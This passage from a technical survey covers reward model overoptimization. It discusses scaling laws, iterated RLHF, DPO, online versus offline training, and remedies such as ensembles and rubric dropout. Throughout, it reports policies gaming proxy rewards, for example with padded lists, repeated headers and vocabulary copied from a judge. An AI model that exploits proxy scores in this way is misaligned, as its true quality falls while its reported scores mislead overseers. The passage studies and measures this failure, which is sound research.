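An upper bound may lie far above anything a policy can achieve, so Aouad and colleagues also proved a lower bound. It holds for a dataset and a proxy that they constructed for the purpose. They take √(2M) responses, rounded down, and compare every pair once. With M = 300,000 this means 774 responses and 299,151 comparisons, and noiseless labels reveal the full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws about eᴷ of the admissible ranked responses at random and picks the highest. This uses at most K nats, and the best of s normal scores lies about σ√(2 log s) above the mean when s is large. As M and K grow, the gain approaches at least

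σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M))))

The two bounds agree when K is the smaller term. When the data term is smaller, the lower bound has √(2M) where the upper bound has 2M, which roughly halves the logarithm at p = 1. With 300,000 comparisons, the useful KL is then between 6.7 and 13.3 nats. At p = 0.001, the lower bound does not apply to a dataset of this size, because the theorem requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which takes 8 million comparisons.

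Noisy labels don't change the upper bound, because its proof doesn't assume that the labels are correct. For the lower bound, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one won, and the loss from ranking errors approaches zero as the number of responses grows. The proof's estimate of that loss is too loose to be useful in practice. When the label noise is on the same scale as the spread of the gold scores, the estimate stays above one standard deviation until there are about 10³⁵ responses.

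The theorem explains why the gold score stops rising, but not why it falls. The constructed proxy assigns each response its expected gold score given the labels, so for any policy that depends only on those labels, the average proxy score equals the average gold score, and raising one raises the other. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget near log(pM) and warn that a larger one risks overoptimization. That risk comes from systematic errors in a proxy, such as the inflated score for response d in the four-response example. The constructed proxy has no systematic errors.

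### Testing the law with a 70B gold model

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public Chatbot Arena dataset, about a third of them on coding, and had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write 600 responses to each. They divided the responses into 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. The gold reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, labeled the pairs. The proxies were Qwen3 base models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

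The evaluation of each proxy used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The result for each M is the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. Because n was chosen using the gold score, these scores are what a developer could achieve by knowing exactly when to stop.

A repeat of the test used *exponential tilting*, which gives each of the 8,192 responses a probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). A larger λ means stronger optimization. In theory, perfectly optimized reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/λ would produce this distribution, so tilting approximates its result without training a policy.

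For the 0.6B proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, the curve a + b√log M fits the peak gold scores with an R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit). Replacing √log M with √M or M gives much worse fits, with R² of 0.803 and 0.571. The paper's summary gives a range of 97% to 99%, which is accurate for clean labels, where R² runs from 0.970 to 0.992 across proxy sizes and both optimization methods. The researchers tried noisy labels only on the two smaller proxies, where R² runs from 0.947 to 0.963.

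These fits are strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with M, but weaker evidence that it grows as the square root of log M. A plain log M fits the 0.6B proxy almost as well with clean labels (0.990) and slightly better with noisy ones (0.954 against 0.951). The two functions have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When rescaled to agree at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. With clean labels, the square root fits the larger proxies slightly better, and the difference is statistically significant.

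The experiment also tests less of the law than the R² values suggest. Both a and b are free parameters, so the fits check the shape of the growth but not its size. Aouad and colleagues do not fit the position of the peak, so they do not test the recommended budget of log(pM).

Another difficulty is that the number of prompts and the number of training steps grew along with M. Each additional 300 comparisons came with a new prompt, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. Part of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest proxies trained for one step, while the largest dataset provided enough for 500. The 2022 experiment is some evidence that the added steps matter little, since extra passes through the same data barely helped.

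There is also a gap between the theory and the experiment, where each response appears in only one pair. In the theoretical model, the winner of a single noiseless comparison averages σ/√π, or 0.56σ, above the mean, and nothing in the labels distinguishes one winner from another, so the gain could never exceed 0.56σ, regardless of M. A trained proxy can do better because it generalizes between similar responses, but the model's independent scores rule this out unless we read each "response" as a whole type of answer. The law may well describe the data correctly for reasons the proof does not capture.

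### Normal scores and simulated annotators

The square root depends on rewards being normally distributed. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* shows that the upper tail of the initial policy's rewards determines how the gain can grow with KL, and that a better alignment algorithm cannot change this. If high scores followed an exponential distribution, the average best of n would grow like log n. The gain would then be roughly proportional to K instead of √K, and the best labeled response would likewise scale as log M instead of √log M. Because these two curves fit about equally well, there is some doubt about the shape of the tails too.

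Aouad and colleagues checked the gold scores on four of the test prompts and found that they were not normally distributed. Skewness, which is zero for a normal distribution, ranged from −0.75 to −0.22, so the longer tail is on the side of bad responses. This is mildly reassuring for the upper bound, because optimization selects from the other tail, and a shorter one lowers the achievable gain. But four prompts are a small sample, and skewness describes the whole distribution, whereas best-of-8,192 depends on its extreme upper end.

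The other weak point is that a reward model supplied every label in the experiment, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a "real-world annotation setup". To simulate noise, they drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. These errors are independent, so a proxy can average them out with enough data. Human annotators also share biases. If most of them overrate long answers, a proxy trained on more comparisons learns that preference more accurately, and the gain in real quality could level off sooner than the law predicts. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

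### Collecting new labels in rounds

The model also assumes that annotators label all their pairs before optimization begins, so it does not cover repeated rounds of RLHF. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025).

In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulated preference training. A 7B gold reward model labeled the pairs. The researchers trained a new proxy on the labels, then used PPO to optimize a policy against it for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410M parameters, and most proxies had 70M. The researchers scored the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

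After one round, the gold score collapsed to below its starting level at a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high KL. Training each new proxy on the pooled comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats.

Pooling could help both because the proxy has four times as much data by the fourth round and because some of that data comes from optimized policies. Wolf and colleagues also trained proxies on the latest 1,000 comparisons alone. These still did much better than the first-round proxy, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. A sample of the same size from all the rounds did slightly better than the latest data, but not as well as the full pool.

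The law of Aouad and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the extra data alone might contribute. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons raises their ceiling by 9% if p = 1 and by 41% if p = 0.001. But the law does not give a usable KL limit for these runs. Even with p = 1, the limit for 1,000 comparisons is only 7.6 nats, and PPO was still producing useful policies far beyond that. The limit assumes that a policy gains as much as possible from each nat, and PPO gains far less.

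Improvement slowed after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The average proxy and gold scores got closer with each round, but averages can hide differences between the two scores on the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of the two scores. At high KL, the distributions still diverged in every round, fastest in the first.

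The policy that each round started from mattered as much as the data. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its output had lost much of its variety, which left PPO with few alternatives to explore. Starting from a blend of the previous policy's weights and its own starting weights worked better and gave steady improvement, but it did not recover the worst runs. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice, although it discarded the previous round's policy training.

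These results only partly test the gain of βd log k that Gao and colleagues predicted for k rounds. Their formula assumes that each round continues from the last policy, which is the variant that failed. It also assumes that the rounds divide a fixed total distance d, but Wolf and colleagues ran every round at full length, far past the point where the first proxy became unreliable. Under the same formula, rounds that long can make things worse, because if each one lowers the gold score, the losses add up.

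The slowdown after three rounds doesn't by itself contradict the formula. At a fixed total distance, log k grows more slowly with each round, by 0.69 with the second, 0.41 with the third and 0.29 with the fourth. But the successful runs returned to the original policy each time, so their distances did not add up, and they improved because their proxies got better. The 2022 prediction holds α and β constant, so it doesn't account for a proxy that improves from round to round. A direct test would divide a single run into shorter rounds and collect new labels before the gold score peaks.

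## The same gap under other training methods

In the experiments described so far, the policy learned to produce responses that a separate reward model scored too highly. Many developers skip that model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, which saves computing time. Two experiments from 2024 found that quality still rises and then falls with these methods, because the policy acts as its own reward model.

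### The reward model inside DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the best-known method of this kind, usually shortened to DPO. They started from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, measured from a reference policy π_ref (normally the model before preference training). Its exact solution is the exponential tilting described earlier, with λ = 1/β:

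π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. For a pair in which response w beat response l, this leaves the DPO loss:

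−log σ(β log(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)))

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the *implicit reward*. It is positive for responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference policy. Minimizing the loss fits this reward to the labels, as in training an ordinary reward model, except that every change to the reward also changes the policy's responses.

The implicit reward also shows why a small β lets the policy move so far from the reference model. A 95% preference corresponds to a three-point lead in implicit reward, which requires the two responses' log ratios to differ by 30 nats at β = 0.1 and by 300 at β = 0.01.

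Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO suffers from overoptimization.

### A peak within the first pass

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* addresses that question for DPO and two related methods. If m is the winner's lead in implicit reward, identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the loss (m − 1)², which penalizes leads both above and below 1. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the lead reaches 1. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, using seven values of β.

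They measured quality by how often GPT-4-turbo preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. Human annotators, not GPT-4-turbo, labeled the training data, so this is not strictly an oracle experiment. If the annotators and GPT-4-turbo judge summaries by different criteria, training on the human labels could lower the win rate even without overoptimization. Each win rate comes from only 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points.

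Overall, though, the win rate clearly rose and then fell as KL increased for all three methods. Most runs with a small β did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. That is about 180 steps with batches of 128 pairs, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150. DPO and SLiC produced similar curves with another model, Gemma2-2b, on Anthropic's dialogue data.

IPO overoptimized less than the other two methods, and the 6.9B model showed little or no decline under IPO. The 1B model moved much further from its reference policy and got worse almost immediately. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affected where the peak occurred, but they held the proxy fixed. In DPO, a larger policy is also a larger proxy, so the two results are compatible.

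The reinforcement learning law from 2022 fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so these data are not enough to distinguish the two laws.

Longer answers explain only part of the decline. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

### Overfitting or overoptimization

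*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that DPO's problem is overfitting to the training set and is unrelated to reward hacking, since DPO never uses a reward model to score newly generated responses.

The early peak counts against this, because the model has seen each example at most once during the first quarter of the first pass and has had little chance to memorize them. Among models of the same size, neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate.

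Even a perfectly measured held-out loss would miss much of what the policy does. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compares training runs of a 4B Qwen3 model at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02, with the learning rate scaled to match. After the first epoch, the validation losses differed by at most 0.005 nats, while the KL divergence was about three to four times as large at the smaller β. The loss depends on β times the log ratio, so halving β and doubling the log ratio leaves it unchanged. But for small changes, KL grows with the square of the log ratio, so doubling the log ratio roughly quadruples the KL.

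The 2024 paper's explanation is that preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the dataset contains two conflicting labels, one ranking the first response above the second and the other ranking the second above the first. The DPO loss is lowest whenever these two responses have equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 1% and the third response 98%, although no annotator has seen the third response.

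The researchers also trained a small recurrent network on one preference between two short sequences. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. DPO never checks such sequences, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy would generate them during training and the reward model would score them, though not always correctly.

### The same labels with and without sampling

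Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used a true oracle to measure the effect of this lack of checking. They trained an 11B gold preference model on each of four public datasets and used it to relabel the training pairs. For the offline method, they trained 770M policies directly on these pairs. For the online method, they first fitted a 770M proxy to the same pairs, then used it to label new responses written by the policy. Both methods used the IPO loss.

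The gold model was also the judge in the final evaluation, which compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent was trained online with the gold model's labels, so its training used information that the other policies lacked.

Both methods overoptimized. At the same KL, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best results were better on all four datasets. The gap was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the Chat Arena and harmlessness data. The researchers tuned only the offline method's settings, so tuning is unlikely to explain the online method's advantage. Extra information cannot explain it either, because all of the proxy's information came from the same pairs.

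Tang and colleagues tested five explanations.

| Proposed cause of the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more kinds of response | Save the online data, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena |
| Offline responses are of poor quality | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Win rate stays low |
| Offline policies judge preferences less accurately | Compare accuracy with win rate | Proxies judge better than policies, but a policy's accuracy does not predict its win rate |
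| The loss compares winners with losers | Train on the winners alone | Gap remains, except on Chat Arena |
| The policies are too small | Repeat with 3B and 11B policies | Gap narrows slowly |

In the first test's control, offline training on the saved data in their original order repeats the online run exactly, because the policy makes the same updates. Shuffling the data thoroughly did harm, even though the responses and labels were the same, but shuffling them lightly did not. A comparison therefore helps most when the policy is currently likely to write the responses in it.

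Coverage seems to play some part. When the policy trained on winners alone, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Larger policies also made better use of the shuffled data on two of the three datasets.

The second result is more surprising. Policies trained offline on data from a strong policy ended up far worse than that policy, although in theory offline training should improve on it. A further comparison suggests this happened because good responses were less useful when they were far from anything the starting policy would write. Pairs with one response from the starting policy and one from an online policy at step 800 worked better than pairs from steps 800 and 4,000.

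So none of the five explanations accounts for the whole gap. Data close to the policy being trained helped most reliably. Repeatedly collecting new pairs would make an offline method nearly online. Tang and colleagues do not think offline methods must always do worse.

### Why sampling helps

The T5 and Pythia models in these studies are small and old. Later work has mostly tried to explain the results. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, blame the restraint built into the loss. Let ρ be the winner's log ratio minus the loser's. Near the start of training, where ρ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

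log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term favors the winner, and the last term limits how far the policy moves. When both responses are sampled from the policy, the average gradient of ρ²/2 is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the last term works as a KL penalty. With fixed data, this holds only near the reference policy. Further away, the term limits changes in the probabilities of responses in the dataset but lets other responses gain probability. In a four-action example, the two gradients differed more as β shrank and could point in opposing directions.

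Nguyen and colleagues also tested DPO-style methods on summarization and dialogue with a gold reward model, so their study is a partial replication. At β = 0.01, nearly all the earlier remedies they tried still overoptimized.

Weak restraint is probably not the only cause, judging by the summarization experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that online and offline training have the same best solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and the optimization is exact. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues then looked for the assumption that fails in practice, using DPO as the optimizer for both methods so that the choice of algorithm could not cause the difference.

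They favor the idea that judging a response is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from the pairs, and online training then searches only for policies that do well under such rules. This fits the proxies' greater accuracy in the 2024 experiment, although reading both responses together may have given them an unfair advantage.

On this account, the quality of the judge limits how well online training can work. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports experiments with 8B and 70B models in which a designated "Ground-Truth Judge" either labeled a fixed dataset or guided online training directly. Online training did better in every setting, scoring 85.5% against 81.0% on the AlpacaEval benchmark in one 70B case. But the online policies in these experiments had access to the judge itself. When developers have only a fixed set of labels and must train a reward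 model first, online training is not necessarily better, according to the paper.

### Changing weights, selecting outputs and changing prompts

Developers can also optimize a model without training it, by selecting among its outputs or rewriting its prompt. Rewriting a prompt seems much weaker than training, so it might do less damage when the proxy is wrong. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) tested this in a model with five possible outputs, small enough to calculate exactly.

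| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Prompt feature f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | −1 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2 |

The average true reward starts at 0.3085. Proxy A overrates d and e, which are rare. Proxy B's serious error is in scoring a, which is worthless and makes up half the output.

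Weight training is exponential tilting by the proxy score, with λ up to 20. Selection is best-of-n with n up to 4,096. Prompting multiplies each base probability by exp(t × f), with t limited to the range −2 to 2. Changing t can only shift probability toward one end of the list or the other.

| Method | Best true reward, proxy A | Final true reward, proxy A | Final true reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
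| Weights | 0.666 | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Selection | 0.680 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Prompts | 0.607 | 0.603 | 0.042 |

(The paper gives most of these values. The best result for prompts and the final results for weights and selection under proxy B follow from its inputs.)

Under proxy A, all three methods first move probability from a to c, which raises the true reward. With selection, the true reward peaks at n = 8, then declines as selection returns e more often, and is below its starting level by n = 87. The prompt is limited to t = 2, where it still gives c 47% of the probability and e only 11%. Without this limit it would not be safe, since at t = 4 the true reward would be 0.40, about the same as for weight training.

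Under proxy B, the prompt moves t in the opposite direction, and at t = −2 output a has 92% of the probability. The limit gives little protection because the error is close to the starting point. Putting all the probability on a requires a shift of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, compared with log 200, or 5.3 nats, for e. The prompt shifts the distribution by 1.22 nats under proxy A and nearly doubles the true reward, while a shift of just 0.44 nats under proxy B reduces the true reward by 86%.

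A KL limit bounds how much the average gap between proxy and true reward can grow. Wahi shows that the bound is M√(KL/2) if the proxy's errors span a range of width M. Under proxy B, M is 0.95, so a KL of 0.44 nats allows the gap to grow by at most 0.44. It actually grows by 0.39, so the guarantee holds, but it allows a large gap on a scale from zero to one.

These numbers don't establish a general ranking of the three methods. Wahi chose the prompt feature and the limits for illustration, and real prompts may not shift probabilities along a single line. The methods also reach their final values at different KL. More generally, a limited optimizer is safe only if it can't reach the proxy's serious errors.

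Wahi also cites a production system in which an automated search revised a prompt to suit a language model judge. One revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

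## Testing remedies against an oracle

Without an oracle, a developer cannot easily tell whether a remedy for overoptimization worked. A lower proxy score may mean that the remedy made the proxy harder to exploit, or only that it stopped the policy from learning. With an oracle, the developer can check whether the remedy raises the gold score, which is what counts as success whatever happens to the proxy score. Both the peak gold score and the final one matter. A developer without an oracle doesn't know when the peak occurs, so a remedy that only slows the decline afterwards can still be useful.

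### Several reward models instead of one

One remedy is to train several proxies and combine their scores, in the hope that if one scores a response too highly, the others won't. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this with the 2022 design. Coste and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's 7B reward model as the oracle, a 1.4B policy, and proxies with 7M, 44M or 1.3B parameters. In one version of the training data, they made 25% of the labels wrong to match roughly how often human annotators disagree. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same labels, including any wrong ones. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

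If rᵢ is the score from proxy i and k is the number of proxies, the three rules for combining scores are

mean: m = (1/k) Σ rᵢ

worst case: the lowest rᵢ

uncertainty-weighted: m − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − m)²

The last rule subtracts a multiple of the variance, so it penalizes responses on which the proxies disagree. Here are invented scores from three proxies for two responses.

| Response | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 | Proxy 3 | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
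|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Proxy 3 scores B far too high. The mean ranks B first because this one error outweighs two reasonable scores. The other two rules rank A first, but the uncertainty-weighted rule would rank B first if λ were below about 0.15.

Unlike the mean, the two cautious rules can change their rankings when a proxy's arbitrary zero point shifts. Subtracting 5 from both of proxy 3's scores leaves its predictions unchanged, but the worst case becomes −4.2 for A and −1.7 for B, which puts B first. The uncertainty-weighted ranking flips too. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))² to the training loss, which keeps the scores for each pair centered near zero.

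Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44M proxies and clean labels, the final gold scores for all three rules were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single proxy. With noisy labels, the advantage was up to about 75% (the paper's abstract gives 70%). The mean overoptimized on noisy labels, but the two cautious rules did not.

These percentages partly reflect how far performance with the single proxies had fallen by the end of the run. They also look less dramatic when responses are compared prompt by prompt. On noisy labels, the responses chosen by the ensembles beat those chosen by a single 44M proxy about 58% of the time. With 1.3B proxies, responses chosen by the ensemble mean won 72% of the time, and those chosen by the uncertainty-weighted rule won 74%.

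The results for individual proxies bear on a 2022 conjecture that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust. The five 44M proxies had slightly different losses, but these did not predict which ones were overoptimized. The proxy with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while some with lower losses were.

With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single proxy, this took a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold score a lot. On noisy labels, the variance among the proxies grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving toward responses that the proxies scored differently.

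### Errors that every proxy shares

All five proxies in these ensembles started from the same pretrained model, so they may have shared many errors. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested how much this matters. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes (220M, 770M and 3B), varying only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times on human preference data. This produced 25 reward models per task and size, from which they built ensembles of five whose members differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed.

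The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out data. The 3B models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

People labeled the training data, so this was not strictly an oracle experiment. The main evaluator was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons. It scored summaries chosen by best-of-n with a single 3B proxy above the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of proxies with different fine-tuning seeds raised this win rate to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of proxies with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

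Reinforcement learning moved the policies further and produced clear overoptimization, which was most common with single proxies and frequent with fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, the judge's score fell only when the proxies were the smallest models. Scores from a second judge, a general-purpose PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on the preference data, showed more overoptimization than the first judge's scores, which suggests that a judge trained on the same labels as the proxy can underestimate overoptimization.

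A formula from Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, shows how quickly shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose m models judge a yes-or-no question. Each model's log-odds for the right answer are normally distributed with mean 1 and variance s², and any two models have correlation c. The sum of the log-odds has mean m and variance ms²(1 + c(m − 1)), so the ensemble is right with probability

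Φ(√(m / (s²(1 + c(m − 1)))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 2, one model is right 69% of the time and five independent models 87%. With a correlation of 0.5, five models reach only 74%, and no number of models can exceed 76%. This fits Coste and colleagues' observation that going from three to four proxies helped noticeably, while a fifth usually added little.

All ensemble members shared some errors, even when their pretraining differed. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote about half their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Policies trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied longer passages from the source. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

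No rule for combining scores can catch such an error. If the three proxies in the invented example scored a third response 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, that response would rank first under every rule, even if the oracle ranked it last. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble is a good sign of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but a poor one far from the training data, where the proxies can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

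Later work has reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share most of one network between several scoring layers, train small add-on matrices (LoRA) for each member, or average the members' weights into one model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the work on LoRA and weight averaging varied only the fine-tuning, which was the less useful kind of variation in their own experiments.

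Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Coste and colleagues. One plausible reason is the labels, since in an oracle experiment a preference for long answers is not an error if the gold model shares it. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gave it more opportunity to exploit the proxy.

### Keeping the policy near the proxy's data

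If proxies fail far from their training data, a developer can try to keep the policy close to that data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* does this token by token. Dai and colleagues gave the proxy a second output that predicts the next token in the preference dataset. They call a token unsupported if its predicted probability is zero, though in practice this requires a cutoff because a language model gives every token some probability. During PPO, an unsupported token receives the lowest possible value, which teaches the policy to avoid it. Unlike a KL penalty, this method lets the policy move freely among responses that resemble the proxy's data.

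The oracle was an 8B reward model, and the proxies had between 774M and 2.7B parameters. The proxy agreed with the oracle on 75.9% of pairs of supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs of unsupported ones, which is not far above chance. This is more direct evidence than Gao and colleagues had for their view that the gold score falls because the policy leaves the region where the proxy is accurate.

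With the new method, the gold score rose along with the proxy score at all three proxy sizes. Most of the alternatives overoptimized, including ensembles of four proxies that used the two cautious rules. Dai and colleagues also prove that their method converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. The proof doesn't guarantee a high gold score, because "best" means best according to the proxy, which still ranks about a quarter of supported pairs differently from the oracle.

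### Dropping grading criteria at random

For tasks without a checkable answer, such as medical advice, developers often replace the reward model with a rubric, a written list of criteria for each prompt. A language model acts as judge and decides which criteria a response meets. If sₖ is 1 when the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

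In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7B to 8B parameters on such rewards. Their proxy judge was GPT-4o mini. Their gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much. It graded responses to separate test prompts every 20 steps.

In the medical run, an 8B policy was trained on one set of rubrics and tested on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts with criteria written by physicians. The gold and proxy scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In the science run, which used 368 research questions for testing, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in that run, every response reached the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

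Unlike the oracle in most of the earlier experiments, the gold judge is not correct by definition. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises, but they acknowledge that a bias that shifts as the policy's writing changes could.

Their remedy drops a random share f of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. A policy that has learned to satisfy one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", earns the reward for it only some of the time.

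The effect on a response's advantage, meaning its lead over the other responses to the same prompt, can be calculated. Let dₖ be the amount that criterion k contributes to that lead. If the training algorithm drops each criterion independently with probability f, the lead has

mean (1 − f) Σ dₖ and variance f(1 − f) Σ dₖ²

Two responses might each lead by 10 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth one point each. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 5, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and 1.6 for the second, so the training signal is noisier for responses that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and do not claim to show that it explains their results.

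The table gives gold scores for the 8B policies. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a much better policy than any from late in training. But the proxy judge's scores gave little indication that the later policies were worse. At step 600 of the medical runs, the proxy judge accepted 87.7% of criteria without dropout and 87.1% with half of them dropped, while the gold judge accepted 48.7% and 52.3%.

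The medical gains are doubtful because they are small and Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. Their largest medical gain, 3.0 points, comes from a 4B policy that scored 26.2% with half the criteria dropped and 23.2% without dropout. A second run with the same dropout setting scored 23.1%, which is no gain. The science gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points at 8B are more convincing.

A refinement drops similar criteria together. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways and f is 0.5, independent dropout removes all three 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes them half the time. Block dropout raised the late gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points more than independent dropout did across the six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two pairs of runs, and in the earlier pair independent dropout did better.

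### Calibration with a few oracle queries

The remedies so far work without consulting the oracle during training. Wang and colleagues instead use a small number of oracle scores to decide how much to trust each proxy. With one proxy, they choose responses from a distribution proportional to

π(y|x)^α · exp(β r(x, y))

Setting α = 1 gives the exponential tilting described earlier. A β of zero ignores the proxy, and a negative β treats a high proxy score as a bad sign. With several models, each gets its own weight. To set the weights, the researchers

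1. sample responses to a few hundred prompts,
2. score every response with each model and with the oracle, and
3. adjust the weights by gradient ascent to maximize the average gold score of the selected responses.

They first tried this on multiple-choice science questions, using an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could control. The answer key was the oracle, with 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for testing. The base model alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampled and 66.1% when it gave its most likely answer. When the proxy was less than about 40% accurate, roughly the accuracy of guessing, calibration made β negative, and the proxy's choice was then useful as evidence that an answer was wrong.

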